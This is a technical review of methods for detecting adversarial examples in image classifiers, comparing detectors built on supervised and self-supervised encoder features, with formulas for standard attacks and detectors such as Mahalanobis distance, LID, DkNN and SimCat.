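# Self-supervised versus supervised representations for detecting adversarial examples

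## Adversarial examples, encoders and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the method used to create the altered image, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the pair of images to illustrate the problem.

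Engineers can defend against adversarial examples by hardening the classifier, so that it keeps giving the right answer under attack, or by adding a detector, which only flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. Many detectors use the features that an encoder computes from an image rather than its pixels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its representation, often a few hundred or a few thousand entries long.

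A supervised encoder learns from images that people have sorted into classes, while a self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves. It is hard to say which kind gives a detector better features, partly because researchers use the main terms in more than one sense. Almost all the evidence concerns images.

### The definition and the standard attacks

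The cleanest formal definition comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let $g$ be a classifier that computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and answers with the highest-scoring class. Take an image $x$ that $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

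The last condition only keeps the $d$ pixel values within their valid range. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Carlini and Wagner add that no such norm perfectly matches human perception. Some attacks, such as recolouring or warping an image, are not bounded by these norms.

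An adversarial example is defined relative to one classifier. An image that fools $g$ may leave a second classifier's answer unchanged, and a whole class of detectors depends on this. An attempt that fails to change the answer does not produce an adversarial example, so the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines a detector's success rate over successful attacks only. Studies that also count failed attempts measure something slightly different.

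Most attacks work by running the classifier's training procedure in reverse. The classifier turns its raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, called logits, into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y ,$$

which is near zero when the classifier gives the correct class a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the pixels.

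The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

It is fast and fairly crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ instead, and after each one projects the image back into the permitted region around the original, an operation written $\Pi$:

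$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that fools the classifier, instead of working within a fixed budget. It minimises $\|\delta\| + c\,h(x+\delta)$, where $h$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner first used it against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded every time.

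Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack called FAB that searches for small changes, and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs and no gradients. They built it because PGD can fail without anyone noticing. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published model, dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made PGD effective again. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the classifier's accuracy under attack was lower than its developers had reported.

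These four attacks are still the usual test set. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) evaluates a new detector on exactly these four, at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

### How encoders learn

In the simplest case, developers make a supervised encoder by training a classifier to minimise cross-entropy on labelled images, then removing its last layer, which maps features to classes. Because that layer is simple, training pushes the earlier layers to represent images so that the classes are easy to separate, but does not directly reward them for preserving differences within a class.

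Self-supervised training replaces the human label with a target made from the image. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes it as creating a target for each unlabelled image, then using ordinary supervised learning to predict that target. Families of self-supervised methods differ in the target they use.

Contrastive methods, of which SimCLR is the standard example, make two altered views of each image by random cropping, colour shifts and the like. The network has to match each view to its partner among views of other images. The usual loss is InfoNCE. For one image it is

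$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j^-)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $z$ is the representation of one view, the anchor. The positive, $z^+$, is the representation of the other view of the same image, and the $K$ negatives $z_j^-$ come from other images. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, commonly as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and the only negative has similarity 0.3. At $\tau = 1$ the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, so training keeps pushing the two apart. At $\tau = 0.1$ the fraction is 0.993 and the loss is close to zero.

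InfoNCE has the same form as the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that picks the positive out of $K+1$ candidates, so in effect every image is its own class. Two photographs of different dogs therefore count as negatives for each other, and training pushes their representations apart, although a supervised encoder would bring them together. Over a whole dataset, this spreads images roughly evenly across the representation space, with looser classes and narrower gaps between them. This side effect is central to the argument of *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022).

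Self-distillation methods (BYOL, SimSiam, DINO) do not use negatives. One branch of the network learns to predict the output of another branch on a different view of the same image. This task has a trivial solution, in which both branches give the same vector for every image. The methods avoid it by making the branches unequal, for instance by setting the weights of one (the "teacher") to a slow moving average of the other's. Clustering methods such as DeepCluster and SwAV group the representations and use group membership as the target. Papers draw the boundaries between these families differently. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, classify DINO as distillation, while *Investigating Self-Supervised Methods for Label-Efficient Learning* (2024) describes the teacher and its moving average as a usual part of clustering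 methods. Çağatan and colleagues also list a group of methods, such as Barlow Twins and VICReg, that prevent the trivial solution by decorrelating the entries of the representation.

In masked-image modelling, the developer hides large parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them (*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, 2024). The task uses no second view and does not reward the network for ignoring a change of colour or crop. *Investigating Self-Supervised Methods for Label-Efficient Learning* distinguishes pixel reconstruction, which teaches local context, from contrastive and clustering tasks, which are better at teaching what an image depicts. A finding about SimCLR therefore may not hold for a masked-image encoder, though both are self-supervised.

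Image-text training is hard to classify as either supervised or self-supervised. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions, using a contrastive loss in which an image's own caption is the positive and other captions are the negatives. It uses no class labels, and Gupta and colleagues cite it as a case of contrastive self-supervised learning. An earlier survey, *Self-supervised Learning* (2020), also allows the training signal to come from "another modality". But people wrote the captions, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" names the class. A good result from CLIP could come from the contrastive task or from the human descriptions, so it is weak evidence for training without labels.

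Labels can also be introduced after the encoder is trained. A self-supervised encoder outputs vectors, so getting class names from it requires training a small layer, or head, on labelled data. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains a classification head on a frozen SimSiam encoder for its detector, BEYOND, so the complete system is not label-free.

### Two meanings of "supervised"

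In papers on detection, "supervised" usually describes the detector rather than the encoder. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its designer used adversarial examples to build it, and unsupervised if the designer used only normal data. *MEAD* (2022), a paper on evaluating detectors, makes the same distinction. Either kind of detector can use a supervised or a self-supervised encoder. To avoid confusion, we call a detector "attack-trained" if it is fitted on examples labelled clean or attacked, and "clean-only" if its threshold is set using only unattacked inputs.

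Researchers use "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" to describe a method when the term may apply only to its detector or only to its encoder. Mizrahi and colleagues call their detector, U-CAN, unsupervised because it needs no adversarial examples, but it uses classifiers that they trained with labels, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, call their detector, SimCat, self-supervised. Its encoder is a SimCLR network, but the detector is a linear model fitted on images labelled clean or attacked, which makes it supervised in Aldahdooh's sense. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of linear model on features from a supervised encoder. Together with BEYOND, these methods cover all four combinations of a supervised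 or self-supervised encoder with a supervised or unsupervised detector.

| | Attack-trained detector | Clean-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder | Comparison model of Moayeri and Feizi | U-CAN, of Mizrahi and colleagues |
| Self-supervised encoder | SimCat, of Moayeri and Feizi | BEYOND, of He and colleagues |

Only a comparison down a column isolates the encoder. A comparison along a diagonal, such as BEYOND against the supervised comparison model, changes both the encoder and the detector's training data, and the training data alone can make a considerable difference. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) reports results for the same detectors trained with and without attack data. One detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality (an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point), reached an AUC of 0.835 with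 attack data and 0.776 without. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacked inputs above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another detector, which used a topological summary of the network, fell only from 0.884 to 0.873. The paper also warns that results from detectors trained on attack data can make a defense look safer than it is, since a defender cannot know in advance which attack will be used.

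### Detection by trace and detection by disagreement

There are two quite different ways for an encoder's features to reveal an attack.

In detection by trace, the attack moves the features in a recognisable way and the detector flags the movement. SimCat, which relies only on this movement, computes $w^{\top}\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the image and $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and raises an alarm if the result is positive. The detector has no access to the clean original, and clean images already lie far apart from one another, so a large movement is not enough for detection. The attack has to move features in a direction in which clean images do not ordinarily vary. Mizrahi and colleagues make attacks easier to detect by changing the classifier's features. They add small networks to its intermediate layers so that, in their account, features become "more sensitive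 to small changes".

Detection by disagreement compares the attacked classifier's predictions with those from a second encoder that the attack affects less, and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an early version by Monteiro and co-workers, who reasoned that different models make different mistakes on the same attacked input and fed the outputs of two classifiers into a detector. This works only if the second model's predictions mostly stay the same under attack. Carlini and Wagner describe it as well known that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. When that happens, the two models may predict the same wrong class, in which case the attack goes undetected.

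The two methods therefore need encoders with opposite properties. If an encoder were so robust that $\phi(x+\delta)=\phi(x)$ for every perturbation within the budget, every attacked image would receive the same trace score as its clean original, and a trace detector would do no better than chance. The same encoder would be close to ideal for detection by disagreement. An encoder with fragile features could be excellent for trace detection, provided the features move in a consistent direction, but bad for detection by disagreement. So even where self-supervised features are more robust, we can infer that they detect attacks better only if the detector works by disagreement.

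BEYOND combines disagreement and trace, which makes it harder to interpret than its results suggest. It makes 50 altered copies of each input. The disagreement check counts how many copies get the same label from the self-supervised encoder and its head as the input got from the attacked classifier. The trace check measures how close the input's representation is to those of its copies, so it depends on the attack having moved the input's features away from theirs. He and colleagues credit the robust representations of self-supervised models for the method, but their mathematical argument for the trace check assumes that the attack shifts those representations far more than random noise would.

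Two classifiers can also disagree on clean images, so flagging every disagreement causes false alarms. On ImageNet, He and colleagues' target classifier was right on 80.86% of clean images and their self-supervised model on 68.30%. The first must therefore be right and the second wrong on at least 12.56% of images, which means a false alarm on at least one clean image in eight. On CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the accuracies were 91.53% and 90.74%, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.79%. Counting votes over 50 copies gives the detector a threshold to adjust, which a single comparison lacks.

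### Scores, thresholds and attackers

A detector usually outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacked inputs it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate is uninformative without its false-positive rate. He et al. fix the false-positive rate at 5%, which requires only clean images, and then measure the detection rate.

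AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input above a randomly chosen clean one, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Papers write it as a fraction or a percentage, and 50% is chance. AUC is convenient for comparing encoders, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all clean inputs. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at 5% false positives could have an AUC anywhere from 85.5% to 99.5%, depending on how it performs at other thresholds.

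Neither number says how often an alarm is right. That depends on how common attacks are. Take 10,000 inputs of which 1 in 100 is attacked, and a detector with a 90% detection rate at 5% false positives. It catches 90 of the 100 attacked inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495. Of 585 alarms, 90 are correct:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15 .$$

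If a detector catches 90% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 15% of its alarms are genuine when 1 input in 100 is attacked, and less than 2% when 1 in 1,000 is. Experiments often use equal numbers of clean and attacked images (Moayeri and Feizi keep the clean original of every attacked image), and in such a test about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. In a deployed system with 1 attack in 100 inputs, cutting false positives from 5% to 1% would raise the share of genuine alarms to about 48%, while raising detection from 90% to 100% would raise it only to about 17%.

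These rates also depend on what the attacker knows. Aldahdooh and colleagues separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. An unaware attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An informed attacker knows the detector's design and attacks both together, which is called an adaptive attack. The review also covers attackers with partial knowledge of the detector. Older labels such as "gray-box" can be confusing because papers define them differently. In Aldahdooh's review, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier's training data but not its architecture, while He and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the classifier completely and the detector not at all.

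An unaware attacker is much easier to defend against, because the attack isn't designed to keep the features still or to make the second model agree with the first. An informed attacker can add both aims to the loss. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Carlini and a co-author did this against ten published detectors and broke all ten.

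## Detectors that read the supervised classifier's own features

A classifier is a supervised encoder with one more layer on top, so a detector can take its features from the network under attack. These features are useful because a successful attack has to change them. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries, and an attacker who wants a wrong answer must push the features across one of them. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, extend this reasoning to the whole network, arguing that an attacked image starts in its true class and ends up labelled as another, so at least one layer must have moved it. By contrast, an attack made for the classifier may barely move the features of a separate encoder.

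Labels also help because supervised training clusters images by class, which gives a detector a centre for each class from which to measure deviations.

### Distance from the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turn the clusters into a score. They run the labelled training images through a finished classifier and record the features $\phi(x)$ just before the last layer. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ images, they compute a mean, and for all $N$ images together they compute one shared covariance matrix:

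$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix records how widely features ordinarily spread around their class mean in each direction. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with a minus sign so that ordinary images score high:

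$$M(x)=\max_c\;-(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean images hardly vary.

The choice of a shared covariance has a reason behind it. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and all classes are equally common. The log-odds between two classes are then

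$$\log\frac{P(c\mid\phi)}{P(c'\mid\phi)}=(\mu_c-\mu_{c'})^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi+\text{constant},$$

because the quadratic term $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ is the same for both classes and cancels. A standard classifier's log-odds are also linear in $\phi$, so its last layer has exactly the form that such clusters call for. This makes the Gaussian assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since other distributions also give linear log-odds. Lee and colleagues therefore checked it by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, and this rule was about as accurate as the original classifier on three datasets.

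A two-class example shows what the covariance adds. Suppose the features have two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in both classes. Class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (6, 0). A clean image of class A has features (2, 0.5). Its squared distance is $2^2/4+0.5^2/0.25=2$ to A and $4^2/4+1=5$ to B, so $M=-2$. An attacker then alters an image of class A until its features reach (5, 1.5). Its squared distance is $25/4+2.25/0.25=15.25$ to A and $1/4+9=9.25$ to B. The nearest class is B, so the attack has succeeded, and $M=-9.25$. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, 5% of points lie at a squared distance above 5.99 from the mean, so a threshold of 5.99 would flag the attacked image and pass the clean one.

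Euclidean distance would rank the attacked image as more typical than the clean one, because the attacked image is 1.80 from the centre of B and the clean image is 2.06 from the centre of A. The detector flags the attacked image because of the second entry, which hardly varies among clean images. If the attack had moved the features to (5, 0), the detector's squared distance to B would be 0.25, and the attacked image would look more typical than the clean one. An attack therefore triggers the detector only if it moves the features off the line along which the classes differ, as well as across the boundary.

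Lee and colleagues add two refinements. Before scoring an image, they nudge its pixels in the direction that raises $M$, which tends to separate normal from abnormal inputs further. They also compute a score $M_\ell$ at each of several layers and combine the scores as $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They fit the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression on clean and attacked images. This makes the published detector attack-trained, although the distance at any one layer can be computed without training on attacked images.

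To test the detector on attacks, they fitted it on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. With a 34-layer ResNet (a common image-network design) trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.9% on FGSM, 99.6% on BIM (repeated small FGSM steps, a close relative of PGD), 95.8% on the Carlini–Wagner attack and 91.6% on DeepFool, which looks for a small change just large enough to cross a boundary. When they fitted the weights on FGSM alone, the AUC stayed at 98.9% on BIM and 93.9% on Carlini–Wagner but fell to 78.1% on DeepFool. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the same change lowered the AUC on DeepFool from 95.7% to 72.2%.

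### The dimension of the neighbourhood

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, do not use class means. They start from the idea that clean images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images. An attack that may change every pixel can move an image off that surface in many directions, so the attacked image's neighbours should spread out in more dimensions than a clean image's.

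Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{LID}_F=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

If the data fill an $m$-dimensional surface evenly, $F(r)$ grows like $r^m$ and the formula gives $m$. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

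$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID estimate of about 1.7, while four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The second estimate is higher because most neighbours in a high-dimensional space lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood. LID can therefore distinguish points that a density measure cannot. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a normal and an adversarial point that have the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same estimated density, but LIDs of about 1.5 and 4.4.

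The detector computes one local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate per layer of the classifier, using distances to clean images in random batches of 100, and fits a logistic regression to these estimates. Training requires labelled adversarial examples. The training set also includes images with random noise of the same size as the attack, labelled as harmless, so the regression cannot succeed just by detecting that the pixels have changed. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 82.4% on a one-step gradient attack and 98.9% on a Carlini–Wagner-type optimisation attack. A detector fitted only on the one-step attack still reached 93.3% on the optimisation attack.

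A rival detector in the same experiment, which scored images by the classifier's uncertainty, transferred badly. After training on the one-step attack, it had an AUC of 2.65% on a version of BIM that always runs for 50 steps. An AUC that far below 50% means the detector almost always rated adversarial images as less suspicious than non-adversarial ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the extra steps move the image deep into the wrong class, where the classifier is more certain than it is on clean images.

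The 2018 experiments differ on which layers reveal an attack most clearly. For the optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that LID separated attacked from clean images only in the final, fully connected part of the network, and best at the last layer. That fits the view that labels create the structure that reveals an attack. But Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis scores from earlier layers often detected DeepFool better than scores from the final features, which labels shape most directly.

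Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective at characterising attacks made on a different network from the one that supplies the features, in tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They also reported limits when they varied the attack's confidence, which is how far past the boundary it pushes the image. The result on attacks from a different network supports the original argument for using the classifier's own features, since signs of an attack seem to be clear only in the network used to make it. It also shows a practical weakness, because attackers can often build their examples on a substitute model.

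### The labels and links of neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel compare an image with the training images that the network processes in the most similar way. Their deep k-nearest-neighbours method (DkNN) takes the features at each layer, finds the $k$ closest training images there, and collects their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$ for layer $\lambda$. The nonconformity of a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that carry some other label:

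$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big| .$$

To judge whether that number is unusual, the method computes the same quantity for a set $A$ of clean, labelled calibration images, each with its correct label. The fraction of them that fit their own label no better is

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

DkNN predicts the label with the highest $p_j$ and reports that value as the prediction's credibility. Suppose a network has four layers and $k$ is 75, which gives 300 neighbours in all, and 120 of them have a label other than the predicted one. If only 9 of 750 calibration images have 120 or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own, the credibility is 9/750, or 1.2%, and a detector with a 5% threshold would flag the input. The method needs class labels but no labelled adversarial examples, so it is clean-only.

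DkNN resembles detection by disagreement, with the classifier's early layers replacing the second encoder. Papernot and McDaniel found that these layers often still place an attacked image near training images of its true class. On SVHN, DkNN classified 80.5% of Carlini–Wagner images correctly, compared with 4.7% for the plain network. On BIM images, accuracy rose only from 4.7% to 17.9%. On a traffic-sign dataset, DkNN gave most attacked images a credibility below 0.5, while the plain network often gave its wrong answers on FGSM and BIM images a confidence above 0.9. BIM misled DkNN more than FGSM or Carlini–Wagner did, and Papernot and McDaniel suggest that it gives an image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

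In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) use only the features of the last hidden layer, but add attacked images to the reference set they search for neighbours. They link the input to its nearest reference images and to the neighbours of those images, learn each link's strength from the distances, and train a second network to classify the resulting graph as clean or attacked. The method (LNG) therefore needs labelled attacked images for both the reference set and training.

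### Later scores for the same detectors

In 2024, He and colleagues compared these neighbour-based detectors with their own, BEYOND. They re-ran DkNN and LID, but copied LNG's figures from its original paper because its code was not public. They did not include the Mahalanobis detector. The table gives AUC in per cent on CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet as the attacked classifier. "Seen" means the detector's training included the test attack, and "unseen" means it used only the Carlini–Wagner attack.

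| Detector | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN (no attacks in training) | 61.6 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| LID, seen | 73.6 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 85.9 |
| LID, unseen | 71.1 | 61.3 | 55.6 | 66.2 |
| LNG, seen | 99.9 | 91.4 | 84.0 | 98.8 |
| LNG, unseen | 98.5 | 63.1 | 58.5 | 94.7 |

DkNN is barely better than chance at detecting PGD. LNG detects PGD well if it was trained on PGD, and poorly otherwise. On ImageNet, LID shows the same dependence, with an AUC on PGD of 98.1% when it was trained on the attack and 52.6% when it was not. LNG's AUC fell much less there, from 98.4% to 89.6%, and DkNN's was 78.0%.

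These figures come from a competitor, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they hope to beat. LID's results against Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 show how large the discrepancy can be. Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 98.9%, Lee and colleagues got 82.2% when they ran LID as a baseline on their ResNet, and He and colleagues got 55.7%. All three trained the detector on the attack they tested. But the classifiers differed, and the attack settings may have too, so these numbers don't establish how well LID works in general. Lu and colleagues report that attack settings matter for LID.

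The fall in LNG's score from 91% to 63% on PGD is more trustworthy because LNG's designers reported both numbers. DkNN's low scores on PGD are also consistent with the weakness against BIM that Papernot and McDaniel had reported. All of these scores are for attackers who don't know about the detector, and He et al. note that an attacker who does can bypass both DkNN and LNG.

### Newer detectors on the classifier's layers

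Researchers still build detectors on the attacked classifier's own layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that tries to reconstruct the intermediate features from the final ones. It scores an image by how large the reconstruction errors are and how concentrated they are in a few layers. A second test measures how much the logits change relative to the intermediate features when the detector alters the image. Unlike DkNN and LNG, neither test needs to compare the image with stored training images.

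*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) tracks an image's features through the layers. As in DkNN, the features of an attacked image drift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one. After flagging an image, the method also tries to recover its true class by giving equal votes to the layers that classify attacked images most accurately. Choosing those layers requires attacked images, and the last few layers are useless for the vote.

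Mizrahi and colleagues combined U-CAN, which refines the classifier's intermediate features, with DNR, an older detector that fits support vector machines to such features. They expected DNR to benefit because U-CAN makes the features more clustered. Both DNR and a nearest-neighbour detector improved. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 16/255, U-CAN with DNR had F1 scores of 80.0 on FGSM, 88.5 on PGD, 85.4 on Carlini–Wagner and 77.4 on AutoAttack. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are genuine. It isn't comparable with AUC, because a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7 on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The AutoAttack score is therefore modest, especially for a budget twice the usual size.

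### The same scores without a supervised encoder

None of the four detectors from 2018–2021 strictly needs an encoder trained with labels. LID and LNG use only distances between features, so they can be computed on any encoder's features. DkNN needs labelled training images, but it can search them for an input's nearest neighbours in a self-supervised representation. If it then compares the neighbours' labels with the attacked classifier's prediction, it detects attacks by disagreement. The Mahalanobis score can use class means computed from a labelled dataset's self-supervised features, or it can drop the classes.

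In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) detected outliers without class labels. Outliers here are images from a different source than the training data, such as house numbers given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. They trained a ResNet-50 with a SimCLR-style contrastive loss and planned to cluster its features automatically, but a single cluster worked best on features from the last block. Their score is therefore the Mahalanobis distance from the mean feature vector of all training images. For comparison, they trained a supervised network of the same design for equally long and also used Mahalanobis distance on its features.

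The self-supervised features did at least as well overall. Sehwag and colleagues say that these features did better on 56% of sixteen dataset pairs, but their results table lists 23 pairs, with the self-supervised features scoring higher on 15, lower on 5 and the same on 3. Some gaps are wide in each direction. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and texture images as the outliers, the AUC was 82.9% for the self-supervised features and 98.8% for the supervised ones. With ImageNet as the training data and ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of outliers, the AUC was 45.2% for the self-supervised features and 75.5% for the supervised ones.

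Another comparison, on a single pair of datasets, suggests that the training objective matters more than the labels. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of about 55% on features from ordinary supervised training and 69.6% on features from self-supervised contrastive training. When Sehwag and colleagues added labels to the contrastive loss, counting images of the same class as positives, the AUC rose to 72.1%.

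These results may not carry over to attacks, which Sehwag and colleagues did not test. They expect outliers to lie far away in the feature space because outliers lack the content that the encoder learned to represent, but an attacked image keeps nearly all of its original content. *SSD* does show that label-free features can capture ordinary variation well enough for a distance score to work. Detection by trace requires this, but it also requires the attack to move the features outside that variation. The best layer may differ too. Sehwag and colleagues got their best results from the last block, while Lee and colleagues often detected DeepFool better with earlier ones.

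The argument that an attack must leave a detectable trace is also weaker for a separate self-supervised encoder, because the attack only has to move the attacked classifier's features across a decision boundary. LID was ineffective when Lu and colleagues measured it in a network other than the one the attacker had used. Their networks were ordinary classifiers, so a self-supervised encoder might behave differently. This weakness disappears if the attacked classifier is itself a small head on the self-supervised encoder, because the attacker then has to change the self-supervised features to change the answer.

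## The same linear detector on both kinds of features

In 2021, Moayeri and Feizi compared SimCat, their linear detector on SimCLR features, with the same detector on supervised features. The SimCLR features scored higher at every training-set size, but the reason is unclear because the encoders differ in more than their use of labels.

### How the comparison works

Both encoders are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and both describe an image with 2,048 numbers. Moayeri and Feizi froze them, so that only the detector learned anything about attacks. SimCat flags an image $x$ when $w^\top\phi(x)+b>0$. It finds the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ by minimising

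$$\sum_i L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,(\|w\|^2+b^2),\qquad \lambda=1,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $y_i$ marks training image $i$ as clean or attacked. The second term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when there are few training images. This is regularised logistic regression. It has a single minimum, so neither encoder can benefit from a lucky training run. To name the type of attack, SimCat fits one set of weights per attack and picks the attack with the highest score.

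Moayeri and Feizi kept each attacked image and its clean original together when they divided the images into training and test sets, so no test image has a near-copy in the training set. Five examples of one attack, with their clean originals, make ten training images, and five examples of each of eight attacks make 80. Training with unrelated clean images instead also worked well enough. They averaged each score over ten random draws of the training images but didn't report how much the scores varied between draws.

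On SVHN, the attacks were 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or 1.0 in $L_2$. The ImageNet test used eight attacks. Moayeri and Feizi made the Carlini–Wagner images themselves and took the other seven sets from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020). These are PGD in both norms, an attack on the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, a warping attack (StAdv), a recolouring attack (ReColorAdv), and two perceptual attacks (PPGD and LPA). The perceptual attacks limit the change in a neural network's internal activations instead of in the pixels.

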